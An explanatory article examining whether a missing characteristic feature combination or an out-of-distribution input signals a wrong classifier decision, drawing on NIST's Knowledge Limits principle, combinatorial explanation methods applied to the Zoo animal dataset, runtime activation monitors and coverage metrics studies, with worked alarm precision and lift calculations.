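# Does a missing characteristic feature combination signal an inaccurate AI decision? Knowledge limits and out-of-distribution inputs

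## What does it mean for a decision to lie outside what an AI system knows?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. The input might be a photograph, a row of medical measurements or a description of an animal, and the classes might be species, diagnoses or just "approve" and "refuse". Good classifiers are right most of the time, but a wrong answer usually looks just like a right one, so researchers have looked for warning signs in the inputs. One possible sign is a missing combination of features. Some features occur together in members of one class and almost nowhere else, so an input assigned to that class without them seems suspect. Another is a combination of features that was absent from the classifier's training data. Whether either sign is associated with wrong decisions is an empirical question.

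A *feature* is a property of an input that a classifier can use. Some features come with the data. For example, a table of animals might record whether each one lays eggs and how many legs it has. A neural network that classifies photographs receives only pixel values and computes further features from them, layer by layer. Developers fit the classifier to *training data*, examples that usually come with their correct answers. The fitted classifier returns a class for each new input, in most cases with a *confidence* score, which people usually read as the probability that the answer is right.

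SpeciesNet, Google's classifier for pictures from motion-triggered wildlife cameras, was trained on more than 65 million labelled images and covers 2,498 categories. *Where wild things roam* (Birch and Morris, 2026) reports that it names a species for 83% of test images, and that 94.5% of those names are correct. About 55 in every 1,000 species names are therefore wrong, and a park ranger can't tell from the average which ones they are.

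### NIST's Knowledge Limits principle

In September 2021, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021). The last of its principles for AI systems that explain their outputs is Knowledge Limits. A system that meets this principle operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it reaches sufficient confidence in its output. If either condition fails, the system should report this and give no judgment. Withholding a decision in this way, or passing it to a person or another system, is called *rejection*.

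Phillips and colleagues use a system that identifies bird species to illustrate the two ways of reaching a knowledge limit. If a user submits a picture of an apple, the input is outside the system's domain and no species name could be correct, so the system should respond that the image contains no bird. If a user submits a badly blurred picture of a bird, the input is within the domain, but the blur leaves the system's confidence in its best answer below the threshold. The system should then respond that the image contains a bird but is too poor to identify it.

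The final principle joins its two conditions with "and", but the August 2020 draft joined them with "or", according to the summary in Nextgov's *NIST Releases Core Principles to Judge ‘Explainable AI’* (2020). A bird classifier that labelled the apple a robin with 99% confidence would have passed under the draft, where sufficient confidence was enough, but it fails under the final wording. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out a similar possibility, that a cat-dog classifier may confidently label an airplane if the airplane happens to have features that separate cats from dogs. Even when confidence is high, it is still necessary to check that the input belongs to the domain.

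Google's *SpeciesNet* implements both limits. According to its documentation, the system returns "blank" when its confidence that a picture contains no animal is high enough. When the score for a species is too low, it moves up to a genus, a family or simply "animal", and it returns "unknown" if no rule yields an answer. If it is given the country where the photograph was taken, it can also exclude species that its rules disallow there. Without that information, it may report a kangaroo in a photograph from England.

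Anyone applying the principle still has to decide what counts as outside the domain, how a system could detect this from the input alone, and how much confidence is sufficient.

### Unfamiliar inputs

The training data engineers manage to collect can differ a good deal from the conditions they specify for a system. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built a network to find the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Their design conditions included clear daylight, a fully visible runway and an aircraft within set ranges of position and angle. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 existing training images (about 64%) met the position and angle ranges, so they removed the rest before training.

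Most research on unfamiliar inputs concerns the training data. An *in-distribution* input comes from the same source, statistically speaking, as the training examples; an *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input does not. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, find three concepts of OOD input in the literature:

- A *novel-class input* has a true class that is missing from the classifier's list of answers. Their example is a frog shown to a classifier whose only answers are "cat" and "dog". For SpeciesNet, the musky rat-kangaroo was such a case until an Australian group trained a version that included it.
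- *Covariate shift* alters the input and leaves the correct answer alone, as rain, poor light or a faulty sensor might. Guérin and colleagues brightened test photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. A network that classified 93.7% of the originals correctly managed 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4.
- An *adversarial change* is deliberate. Someone alters a photograph of a cat by amounts too small for a person to notice, choosing the alterations so that the classifier confidently labels it a truck.

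Researchers define "out-of-distribution" (OOD) differently, which makes their results hard to compare. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on detecting OOD inputs, uses the term only for new classes. It treats covariate-shifted inputs as in-distribution on the grounds that the classifier should handle them. Dario and colleagues count adversarial attacks as a source of in-distribution errors. To interpret a success rate for OOD detection, a reader needs to know which inputs the testers counted as OOD.

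The boundary is also unclear. At a brightness factor of 2, the CIFAR-10 network still classifies four in five pictures correctly. The definition doesn't settle whether pictures this bright are OOD, so someone has to choose a threshold. Guérin and colleagues even hold that only the training examples themselves are unambiguously in-distribution.

### Familiar or unfamiliar, right or wrong

One boundary avoids this problem, because it refers only to whether answers are correct. Guérin and colleagues define the *model scope* as the set of inputs that a model decides correctly. Write f(x) for the answer of model f on input x, and Ω(x) for the true answer. The scope of f, within the set X of all inputs for the task, is then

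D_f = { x in X : f(x) = Ω(x) }.

The scope is specific to one model, and it will probably change if developers retrain the network or change its architecture, even with the same training data. Nobody can list everything in the scope, because that would require the true answer for every possible input, so Dario and colleagues call the definition purely theoretical. But it is easy to check whether a single input is in the scope if its true answer is known. Researchers can therefore test a *monitor*, a component that checks each decision during operation and raises an alarm on suspect ones. They run the classifier and the monitor on labelled examples and count how many alarms fall on wrong answers.

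An AI system can be right or wrong on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, which gives four possible cases. Guérin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 pictures include an example of each.

| | Right: inside the model scope | Wrong: outside the model scope |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar: in-distribution** | An ordinary photograph of a cat, labelled "cat" | An ordinary photograph of a frog, labelled as something else |
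| **Unfamiliar: OOD** | The cat photograph, strongly brightened and still labelled "cat" | A brightened photograph of a dog, labelled "plane" |

Familiarity is an imperfect guide to correctness. A monitor that raises an alarm on every unfamiliar input needlessly rejects the brightened cat and accepts the ordinary frog with its wrong label. The second mistake is the dangerous one in, say, a landing system. Tests have found that detecting OOD inputs and detecting errors are different tasks.

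Novel-class inputs differ from other unfamiliar inputs because the system may have no correct answer to give. A classifier that can only answer "cat" or "dog" cannot be right about a frog. A system can still be right about a novel-class input if its possible answers include broader categories. An early version of SpeciesNet had no correct species name for a musky rat-kangaroo, but "animal" would have been correct.

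The model scope also differs from NIST's knowledge limits. Suppose the bird classifier identifies the blurred bird's species correctly, with 30% confidence. The decision is inside the model scope because it is correct, but outside the knowledge limits on any sensible threshold because most answers like it are wrong. Model scope depends on whether each individual decision is correct, whereas reliability is a property of a whole group of similar decisions. A lucky guess therefore falls inside the model scope, though it would be odd to say the system knew the answer.

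### Two ways for a pattern to be absent

"The pattern is absent" can mean that an input lacks a combination of features typical of the class the system assigned it to, or that the input's whole pattern of features never occurred in training. Evidence about one of these conditions is not evidence about the other.

The idea of a characteristic combination comes from work on explanation. In *Combinatorial Methods for Explainable AI*, Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2020) set out to justify a classifier's decision that a tortoise is a reptile. They used a database that describes animals by fifteen yes-or-no features and the number of legs, which has six possible values. No single feature distinguishes reptiles, since 55.2% of the non-reptiles also lack hair and 79.2% also lack feathers. No pair of features distinguishes them either. But only reptiles in the database are egg-laying, non-aquatic and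 four-legged, and only reptiles are non-aquatic, toothless and four-legged. Each of these is a *t-way combination*, a particular set of values for t features, here with t = 3. It is *characteristic* of reptiles because it occurs in members of the class and is absent or rare outside it. A program can find such combinations. Kuhn and colleagues offered their presence as a reason to accept a classification, but treating their absence as a reason for doubt is a further step that needs its own evidence.

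The other reading concerns the whole pattern. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) examined a layer close to a neural network's output. For any input, some neurons in that layer are on (their value is above zero) and the others are off. The *activation pattern* records which are on. After training, Cheng and colleagues stored, for each class, the patterns produced by correctly classified training images. Their monitor raises an alarm when a new input's pattern is not among those stored for the class the network chose. In their illustration, a network classifies a scooter as a car, and the scooter's pattern matches none of the stored ones.

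Either condition can hold without the other. A snake has no legs, so it lacks both of the four-legged combinations above, but its whole pattern is familiar if the training data contain another snake with the same values for all sixteen features. A hypothetical venomous tortoise that matches the ordinary tortoise in every other respect has both combinations, though its whole pattern may well be new.

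A whole pattern can easily be missing because so many are possible. Fifteen yes-or-no features and one with six values allow 2¹⁵ × 6 = 196,608 patterns, far more than the number of animals anyone is likely to put in such a table. A layer of 40 neurons, the size that Cheng and colleagues monitored in a network for reading handwritten digits, allows about 1.1 trillion. Most of these will never occur, but a new input counts as unseen even if it differs from the closest stored pattern in only one neuron. Cheng and colleagues therefore also built versions of the monitor that accept near matches.

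A missing combination is ambiguous because a class can have several characteristic combinations, and a member can lack one while having another. Snakes, for example, are reptiles without legs. An input that lacks every characteristic combination of its assigned class is more suspicious than one that lacks just one, so a test should specify which condition triggered the alarm. Having the right features also doesn't guarantee a right answer. Li and colleagues' airplane could get its confident label precisely because it has features that, among cats and dogs, only one of the two classes has.

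### How to score an alarm

Either kind of absence can serve as an alarm. To see how good an alarm is, consider a hypothetical classifier that makes 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong, and a monitor that raises an alarm on 100 of the 1,000.

| | Wrong decisions | Right decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| **No alarm** | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| **Total** | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

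Four measures describe the table:

- The *base error rate* is the share of all decisions that are wrong: 50 / 1,000 = 5%.
- *Alarm precision* is the share of alarms that fall on wrong decisions: 30 / 100 = 30%.
- *Alarm recall* is the share of wrong decisions that raise an alarm: 30 / 50 = 60%.
- *Lift* is alarm precision divided by the base error rate: 30% / 5% = 6.

A lift above 1 means that an error is more likely when there is an alarm, and a lift of exactly 1 means that the alarm carries no information about errors. Here a decision with an alarm is six times as likely to be wrong as a decision picked at random, but it is still probably right, since 70 of the 100 alarms fall on correct decisions. This is because correct decisions outnumber wrong ones by nineteen to one, even though the alarm flags 60% of the wrong decisions (30 of 50) and only about 7% of the correct ones (70 of 950).

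Whether the alarm signals an error therefore has no simple yes-or-no answer. A person who rechecks the 100 flagged decisions will find 30 errors, compared with about 5 in 100 decisions picked at random, so the check could be well worth the time. But 70 of the flagged decisions are correct, so anyone who assumes that a flagged decision is wrong will be mistaken more often than not. A system that automatically rejects every flagged decision loses those 70 correct answers to avoid 30 wrong ones, and 20 of the 900 decisions it lets through (2.2%) are still wrong.

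Real monitors can have the same profile. Cheng and colleagues' digit network misclassified 1.19% of the images in a validation set, but 10.70% of those whose activation pattern had no exact match in the store. That is a lift of about 9, yet roughly nine in ten alarms were still raised on correct decisions. A monitor can also do little better than picking images at random. Dario and colleagues' runway detector failed on 20.2% of ordinary test images, and the figures they give for their OOD monitor on those images work out at a precision of about 21% and a lift of about 1.06.

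Lift alone can mislead. Recall equals lift multiplied by the share of decisions that raise an alarm (in the invented table, 6 × 10% = 60%), so a monitor with the same lift of 6 that raised an alarm on only 1% of decisions would miss 94% of the errors. Lift also has a maximum, because precision cannot exceed 100%. The maximum is 20 when the base error rate is 5%, and just under 5 for the runway detector. A lift of 4 therefore means a precision of 20% at the 5% base error rate, but about 81% for the runway detector.

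## How are characteristic feature combinations found, and what follows when one is missing?

To use a missing combination as a warning, one first needs a list of the combinations characteristic of each class. The method for finding them comes from software testing. Kuhn and Kacker (2019) introduced it, along with a prototype tool called ComXAI, in *An Application of Combinatorial Methods for Explainability in Artificial Intelligence*, and Kuhn and colleagues presented both again in their 2020 paper on the tortoise.

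### Borrowing from fault location

Suppose testers run a program thousands of times with different settings, a few runs fail, and the testers want to know which settings are responsible. Studies of real bugs found that most depend on one or two settings and progressively fewer on three or more, so it makes sense to look for small combinations. The testers list every t-way combination (a set of values for t settings) in the failing runs, then cross out those that also occur in a passing run.

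Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021) explain in *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* that if a combination occurs in a passing run of a deterministic program, which always responds to the same input in the same way, that combination can't be enough to cause a failure. The remaining combinations in failing runs are suspects. There may be many of them, so testers often run further tests to find out which ones trigger the failure.

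ComXAI applies the same subtraction to classes. Members of the class take the place of failing runs, and non-members take the place of passing runs:

1. List the t-way combinations of the object that the classifier assigned to the class, starting with t = 1.
2. Remove every combination that also occurs in non-members, except perhaps those that are extremely rare there.
3. If nothing is left, raise t by one and repeat.

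For a whole class, let C_t be the set of t-way combinations found in members and N_t the set found in non-members. The combinations unique to the class are those in C_t but not in N_t, written C_t \ N_t.

In fault location, a tester can check a suspect combination by running the program again. ComXAI has no such step, so combinations left over by coincidence stay on its list. The tool also works from the table of animals without examining the classifier, so if two classifiers called the tortoise a reptile for entirely different reasons, it would give both the same justification.

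### Why the tortoise counts as a reptile

Kuhn and colleagues call their database Animals with Attributes, which is also the name of an unrelated image collection, but their figures fit an older table, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Zoo* (1990). Zoo describes 101 animals, of which five are reptiles: a pit viper, a sea snake, a slowworm (a legless lizard), a tortoise and a tuatara (a lizard-like reptile from New Zealand). The other 96 are non-reptiles, and every percentage in the paper corresponds to a whole number of animals out of 96. For example, Zoo has 20 birds, so 76 of the 96 have no feathers, which matches the paper's 79.2%. The paper's feature values for the tortoise also match the Zoo rows printed in Crowe's *Zoo Animal Classification* (2022).

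The number of combinations to check grows quickly with t:

| t | Sets of features | Possible combinations of values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 36 |
| 2 | 120 | 600 |
| 3 | 560 | 6,160 |
| 4 | 1,820 | 43,680 |

For t = 3, there are 16 × 15 × 14 / 6 = 560 ways to choose three features. Of these, 455 exclude the number of legs and allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations of values each, or 3,640 in total. The other 105 include it and allow 2 × 2 × 6 = 24 each, or 2,520 in total. Each animal has one value per feature, so the tortoise has 560 combinations, one for each choice of three features.

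Besides the two triples already mentioned, Simos, Garn and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Methods for Artificial Intelligence*, list four more that only reptiles have. All six include four legs, and the Zoo data show which reptiles have each one:

| Four legs and ... | Tortoise | Tuatara | Pit viper, sea snake, slowworm |
|---|---|---|---|
| egg-laying, not aquatic | yes | yes | no |
| not milk-producing, not aquatic | yes | yes | no |
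| not aquatic, not toothed | yes | no | no |
| not predator, not toothed | yes | no | no |
| not hairy, cat-sized | yes | no | no |
| not milk-producing, cat-sized | yes | no | no |

("Cat-sized" in Zoo means at least as big as a cat, so an elephant qualifies.)

Two statements in the 2020 paper don't fit these data. Kuhn and colleagues write that 5.2% of the animals are milk-producing and four-legged, and that the tortoise shares this pair with non-reptiles. But the tortoise produces no milk, and 5.2% of 96 is only five animals, while the few rows that Crowe prints contain seven four-legged mammals. The figure fits "*not* milk-producing and four-legged", which describes five non-reptiles: two frogs, a newt, a toad and a crab (Zoo lists the crab with four legs).

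The other statement concerns a warning not to assume that the three features that best separate reptiles individually will identify a reptile when combined. Those features are four legs, no teeth and cat size. Kuhn and colleagues write that "many" animals in the database have all three. By their own figures, though, only 2.1% of non-reptiles are both toothless and four-legged. That is two animals, the crab and the platypus, and only the platypus is cat-sized. The warning still holds, because the platypus alone shows that the combination isn't unique to reptiles.

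### Combinations that are unique by chance

Four of the six triples occur in just one reptile, the tortoise, so it is hard to tell whether they are characteristic of reptiles or only of this tortoise.

Raising t makes the problem worse. Unless a non-member has exactly the same values for every feature, the search will eventually find a unique combination, because at t = 16 the combination is the animal's entire description. The same would be true of any five animals chosen at random. A small example in Kuhn and colleagues' 2021 draft describes two birds, two dogs, two bats and two bears by six features. Birds and non-birds have no 4-way combination in common, so every set of four values found in either bird counts as distinguishing. One bird is also the only red animal in the table, so by the draft's definition being red is a distinguishing feature of birds, even though the other bird is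 white.

For a rough estimate in Zoo, suppose 1,000 of the 6,160 possible triples each occur in 2% of animals, regardless of class. Such a triple has about a 9.6% chance of occurring in at least one of the five reptiles and about a 14.4% chance of being absent from all 96 other animals. Both happen about 1.4% of the time, so around 14 of the 1,000 triples would look unique to reptiles by chance. If the search accepted only triples found in at least two reptiles, the expected number would fall below one. Two of the six published triples would pass that filter.

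Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge in the same draft that when a dataset has too few observations for the number of possible combinations, some combinations may be associated with a class only by chance. They planned for later versions of their tool to report how the number of combinations in the data compares with the number needed.

A combination's absence from 96 non-reptiles is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Even if the 96 were a random sample, the combination could still occur in up to about 3% of all non-reptiles (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Suppose a population of 1,000 animals includes 50 reptiles. If a fifth of the reptiles and 3% of the other animals had the combination, it would occur in 10 reptiles and about 28 non-reptiles, so most animals with the combination would not be reptiles.

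Some real animals break the rule. The echidna, an egg-laying mammal of Australia and New Guinea, lives on land and has four legs and no teeth. Zoo includes the platypus but no echidna. If it had included one, neither "egg-laying, not aquatic, four legs" nor "not aquatic, not toothed, four legs" would be on the list. Characteristic combinations are close to sufficient for membership only if new inputs resemble the animals already in the table.

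### Comparing how often combinations occur

Deleting a combination because of a single non-member is a harsh rule for data with noise or exceptions. Kuhn and colleagues' 2021 draft therefore allows a combination x to count as distinguishing if it is sufficiently more common in the class C than among the non-members N:

occurrences(x, C) > T × occurrences(x, N)

The user sets the threshold T, and a higher T requires a stronger association with the class. The draft recommends T = 0 for deterministic software, but this seems to be a mistake. With T = 0, any combination that occurs once in the class would pass, no matter how common it was elsewhere. Requiring that a combination never occur outside the class corresponds to a very large T.

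Whether "occurrences" means a count or a share also matters when classes differ in size. Two of the five reptiles have four legs and produce no milk, as do five of the 96 other animals. This combination is more common outside the class by count, but its share is 7.7 times as high among reptiles (40% against 5.2%), so by share it would be characteristic at any threshold below 7.7.

Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (December 2021) presented this approach as *combination frequency differencing*. It compares how often each combination occurs in members and non-members, whereas the earlier method checked only whether it occurs. They considered it well suited to machine learning because what a system learns depends on how common features are in its training data. They also found that the frequency differences alone make a simple but effective classifier.

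Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2022) then applied the method to physical unclonable functions, circuits whose responses to a string of bits depend on tiny manufacturing differences. Such a circuit can identify a chip, as long as an attacker can't train a model to predict its responses. Preliminary results suggested that the method could find combinations of input bits with a disproportionately strong influence on the response. In *Explainable Validation and Feature Reduction in Machine Learning*, Badorf, Durso and colleagues (2026) used the method to reduce the number of features in a model. It did about as well as principal component analysis, an established technique for doing so.

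Frequencies are more useful than a list of unique combinations for designing an alarm. The meaning of a missing combination depends heavily on how many members have it, and the designer can't work that out from its absence in non-members.

### Reptiles without the reptile combination

Kuhn and colleagues designed their method around what people want from an explanation. They left testing with human subjects for later. Psychologists have found that people who ask "why" usually have a contrast in mind, such as why this is a reptile *rather than* something else. A combination of features found only in reptiles answers that question. Kampel, Simos and colleagues (2021) took up the theory in *An exploration of combinatorial testing-based approaches to fault localization for explainable AI*. They reviewed the properties that researchers have proposed for explainable AI and judged the combinatorial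 methods against them. They also posed research questions and, as a step towards answering them, offered a hypothesis about a possible parallel between software testing, human cognition and brain capacity.

Such an explanation works even if many members of the class lack the combination, but an alarm based on its absence doesn't. Three of the five reptiles in the Zoo dataset lack all six of the tortoise's triples, so a monitor that flagged every "reptile" classification without any of the six would flag most of the real reptiles.

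The legless reptiles do have a triple of their own. Nineteen animals in Zoo have a backbone and no legs: thirteen fish, a dolphin, a porpoise, a seal and the three reptiles. Only the reptiles lack fins, so "no fins, no legs, backbone" identifies exactly the pit viper, the sea snake and the slowworm. Together with "egg-laying, not aquatic, four legs", this triple covers all five reptiles and no other animal in the table. ComXAI would never report the legless triple when explaining the tortoise, because the tortoise doesn't have it. A developer who wants a usable alarm would need to run the search for every member of the class and combine the results.

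In Zoo, even a larger combination can't cover all the reptiles at once. The five reptiles agree on only eight of the sixteen features: they have a backbone and a tail, they have no hair, feathers or fins, they don't produce milk or fly, and they are not domestic. The newt matches them on all eight, so any combination that all five reptiles share also occurs in the newt. Any combination unique to reptiles is therefore missing from at least one of them.

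For some other classes, the characteristic feature or pair is necessary as well as sufficient, at least within the Zoo table. All 20 birds have feathers, and no other animal in the table does. All 13 fish have fins and lay eggs, a pair found in no other animal there. If a classifier labelled the sea snake a fish, the missing fins would correctly reveal the error. How well a missing combination signals an error can therefore differ between classes in the same system.

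What follows from a missing combination also depends on which combination the developer picks. "Feathered and airborne" is as unique to birds as "feathered", but the kiwi, ostrich, penguin and rhea lack it. Adding a feature to a combination can never make it more common in the class, and usually makes it less common. This does little harm when the combination is used to justify a decision, since anything that has it is still a bird. But if its absence triggers an alarm, it raises needless doubts about four birds out of twenty. The 2021 draft's notion of a *minimal* distinguishing combination helps here. Kuhn and colleagues filter out any combination that contains a smaller distinguishing one, which would remove "feathered and airborne" and keep "feathered".

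Stopping at the smallest t that gives a result can also miss combinations that cover more of a class. Four of the five reptiles, all but the sea snake, have no feathers, produce no milk, are not aquatic and have a backbone, and no other animal in Zoo has all four of these features. A search that stops at t = 3 misses this combination, which covers more reptiles than any of the triples above.

A combination may also be missing because of how someone filled in the table. The tortoise in the 2020 paper is Testudo, the mascot of the University of Maryland, and its picture comes from a page on the diamondback terrapin. Terrapins live in brackish marshes and eat snails and crabs. If Testudo were marked "aquatic" in the table, three of the six triples would disappear, and marking it "predator" would remove a fourth. The remaining two apply only to animals at least as big as a cat, which a real terrapin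 isn't. A classifier that called this terrapin a reptile would be right even though all six triples were missing.

### When absence does make an error more likely

Consider first an animal picked at random, before any classifier has labelled it. Suppose a combination occurs in a share s of the members of a class and in no non-members. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, implies that the absence of the combination multiplies the odds that the animal is a non-member by

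1 / (1 − s).

For a random animal, the absence of a truly unique combination always counts against membership, but often only slightly. If one member in five has the combination, its absence lowers the odds of membership by a factor of 1.25. If four in five have it, the factor is 5. If they all do, absence rules out membership.

A monitor faces a different situation. It checks only the inputs that the classifier has assigned to the class, and the wrong ones among them are not typical non-members, because something about them led the classifier astray. Among the inputs assigned to the class, let

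- e be the share that are wrong,
- m_w be the share of the wrong ones that lack the combination, and
- m_r be the share of the right ones that lack it.

The probability that a decision is wrong, given that the combination is missing, is

P(wrong | missing) = e × m_w / (e × m_w + (1 − e) × m_r).

Dividing by e gives the lift of the alarm within that class:

lift = m_w / (e × m_w + (1 − e) × m_r).

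If some decisions are right and some are wrong, the lift is above 1 exactly when m_w is greater than m_r. So a missing combination makes an error more likely only if the classifier's mistakes lack the combination more often than its correct decisions do. A combination can be rare among non-members in general without meeting this condition.

The effect can be large in either direction. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 animals as reptiles and is wrong about 100 of them, so e = 10%. Suppose also that the 900 real reptiles are divided equally among five kinds, as in Zoo.

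| Alarm when the animal lacks ... | Right decisions with an alarm | Wrong decisions with an alarm | Alarm precision | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "egg-laying, not aquatic, four legs" | 540 of 900 | 100 of 100 | 15.6% | 1.6 |
| "egg-laying, not aquatic, four legs" | 540 of 900 | 50 of 100 | 8.5% | 0.85 |
| "no feathers, no milk, not aquatic, backbone" | 180 of 900 | 100 of 100 | 35.7% | 3.6 |
| "no feathers, no milk, not aquatic, backbone" | 180 of 900 | 50 of 100 | 21.7% | 2.2 |

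Even if a missing egg-laying triple flagged every error, more than five in six of the alarms would be false, because so many real reptiles lack the triple. If half of the misclassified animals have the triple, its absence is weak evidence that the decision is right. The four-feature combination does better in both cases, simply because more reptiles have it.

A developer can estimate m_r from labelled members of the class, but five are far too few. If all five members of a random sample share a combination, up to 45% of the class could still lack it, again at 95% confidence. If all 20 members of a random sample share it, that limit falls to about 14%.

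The other quantity, m_w, depends on how the classifier goes wrong. If a classifier labels an animal a reptile whenever it is egg-laying, not aquatic and four-legged, everything it calls a reptile has that triple, including any misclassified echidna, so an alarm for the missing triple would never sound. If a classifier instead ignored teeth, eggs and legs and went by size and colour, most of the animals it wrongly called reptiles would probably lack the triple, and the alarm would add information the classifier hadn't used.

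Similar classes are a further difficulty. Kuhn and colleagues measure the similarity of two classes by the number of combinations that occur in both, divided by the number that occur in either. They expect this value to be low for turtles and wolves and high for dogs and wolves, so fewer combinations would distinguish dogs from wolves. A classifier is presumably more likely to confuse a dog with a wolf than with a turtle, so the alarm may have the fewest distinguishing combinations available where mistakes are most common. Since m_w depends on which mistakes a classifier makes, a developer has to measure it separately for each classifier.

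## Which feature combinations go with classifier errors?

Researchers at NIST and Virginia Tech have measured how missing combinations of named features, such as the season or the average redness of an image, relate to errors. They mostly study combinations that never occurred in the training data, so the model had no chance to learn what they mean, rather than combinations characteristic of a class.

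### Comparing two datasets

In *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) introduced a way to measure such gaps, *set difference combinatorial coverage*. Let S_t be the set of t-way combinations in the source data, used for training, and T_t the set in the target data, where the model will work. The measure is the share of the target's combinations that the source lacks:

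SDCC_t(T \ S) = |T_t \ S_t| / |T_t|

It is 0 if the training data contain every combination in the target and 1 if they contain none.

The first four animals below come from *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025). Suppose a model trained on those four then classifies the last two.

| Dataset | Animal | Hair | Live birth | Habitat |
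|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Orca | no | yes | ocean |
| Source | Wolf | yes | yes | woods |
| Source | Otter | yes | yes | ocean |
| Source | Owl | no | no | woods |
| Target | Echidna | yes | no | woods |
| Target | Penguin | no | no | ocean |

Three features with two values each allow 12 pairs of values, and the source has 10 of them. It lacks "hair, no live birth", which the echidna has, and "no live birth, ocean", which the penguin has. These are two of the six different pairs in the target, so SDCC_2 = 2/6, or 33%. For t = 1 the measure is 0, because each individual value in the target also appears in the source. The measure depends on direction. Six of the source's ten pairs are missing from the target, so swapping source and target gives 60%.

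Lanus and colleagues illustrated the measure with a classifier that decides whether a small satellite image contains an airplane. Ahamed, Aggarwal and colleagues give the details in *ATTL* (2021). They had 21,151 images from Southern California and 10,849 from Northern California. For each image they computed twelve features, the mean and variance of six colour properties, and sorted each feature into three bins. They then counted pairs of one feature value and the true label ("plane" or "no plane"). There are 72 possible pairs.

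The Northern images contained 67 of these pairs and the Southern images only 60, although there were twice as many Southern images. Eight of the 67 Northern pairs (12%) were missing from the Southern images, while one of the 60 Southern pairs (2%) was missing from the Northern images. A network trained on Southern images was 98% accurate on Southern images and 92.19% accurate on Northern ones. Training on Northern images and testing on Southern ones produced no such drop. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, a summary of this work by researchers at both institutions, concludes that the coverage measure could have predicted this result, even though one might expect the larger dataset to be better for training.

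This evidence comes from only two datasets, though, and the missing pairs cannot have caused most of the errors. An accuracy of 92.19% means about 847 mistakes on the Northern images. According to Ahamed and colleagues, fewer than 100 of those images contained a missing pair. Even if the network misclassified all of them, they would account for less than an eighth of the errors. The gap in coverage may instead result from a broader difference between the two regions.

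Ahamed and colleagues also tried to repair the network by adding Northern images to its training data, choosing images with feature combinations that the data lacked. Adding 879 images chosen for missing 5-way combinations raised accuracy on the remaining Northern images to 97.08%, compared with 96.15% for 879 random images. With 150 images, accuracy was 94.22% when they were chosen for missing 3-way combinations and 94.12% when they were random.

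The comparison somewhat favours the targeted method, because the researchers removed the added images from the test. Targeted selection took all the images with missing combinations out of the test, while random selection left most of them in. If those images had an error rate about 11 percentage points higher than the rest, that alone would explain the entire gap at 879 images. It would be evidence that missing combinations go with errors, but not that images with missing combinations make better training data.

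### Checking one image at a time

A monitor can use missing combinations to detect errors only if the inputs with missing combinations are the ones the classifier gets wrong. To test this, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, trained a network on 9,000 upright handwritten digits and tested it on 10,000 digits rotated by various angles.

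They described each image by four features: the digit, whether it has a closed loop, how much ink it contains, and its region on a map. To make the map, they trained a network to compress images into a few numbers and reconstruct them. They then reduced the compressed versions to two dimensions and divided the result into 25 squares. Four features give six pairs per image, and an image counted as "not covered" if at least one of its pairs never occurred among the upright digits.

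The lift and recall below follow from their counts and rounded accuracies, with each uncovered image treated as an alarm.

| Rotation | Uncovered images | Error rate, covered | Error rate, uncovered | Lift | Alarm recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 161 | 4% | 19% | about 4 | 7% |
| 30° | 375 | 24% | 49% | 2.0 | 7% |
| 45° | 1,683 | 51% | 82% | 1.5 | 25% |
| 60° | 2,126 | 69% | 90% | 1.2 | 26% |
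| 90° | 3,152 | 79% | 91% | 1.1 | 35% |

At every angle, the network did worse on images with an unfamiliar pair. The lift falls towards 1 largely because the base error rate rises. When 83% of decisions are wrong, no alarm can have a lift above about 1.2. The low recall is a bigger problem, since 93% of the mistakes at 15 degrees were on images whose pairs were all familiar.

Another problem is that the features include the true digit, which a monitor in operation doesn't have. The closed-loop feature also follows from the digit. A rotated 6 counts as uncovered if no upright 6 fell in its square of the map. If upright 9s fill that square, a network trained on upright digits will tend to answer "9", so the test partly relies on the right answer to predict the error. A live monitor could use the network's answer in place of the true digit, but it would then compare the misread 6 with the upright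 9s, and the 6 might fit perfectly among them.

The choice of features also mattered. Without the map region, Cody and colleagues found no correlation between coverage and error in their initial experiments, because rotation barely changes the loop or the amount of ink. But the region alone wasn't enough. When they treated every image in a square as uncovered if any image there was uncovered, the difference in accuracy shrank, and at rotations of 75 and 90 degrees accuracy was slightly higher on the images counted as uncovered.

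Across whole datasets, between 5% and 10% of the feature pairs in the rotated images were absent from the training data at every angle, while accuracy fell from 95% to 17%. The share of training pairs missing from the rotated images rose steadily from 4% to 28% as rotation increased and accuracy fell. This second measure can help someone compare datasets, but it can't identify a likely error on a single image, because any one image lacks nearly all the pairs in the training data.

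In *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error*, Cody and Freeman (2023) used this reverse measure on six public datasets, including measurements of wines, rice grains and breast tumours. They trained three types of classifier on each dataset, separated the test examples into those classified correctly and incorrectly, and calculated what share of the training combinations was missing from each group. This share differed between the two groups in every case except a decision tree on the yeast data. Cody and Freeman take this as evidence that coverage can be used to anticipate errors.

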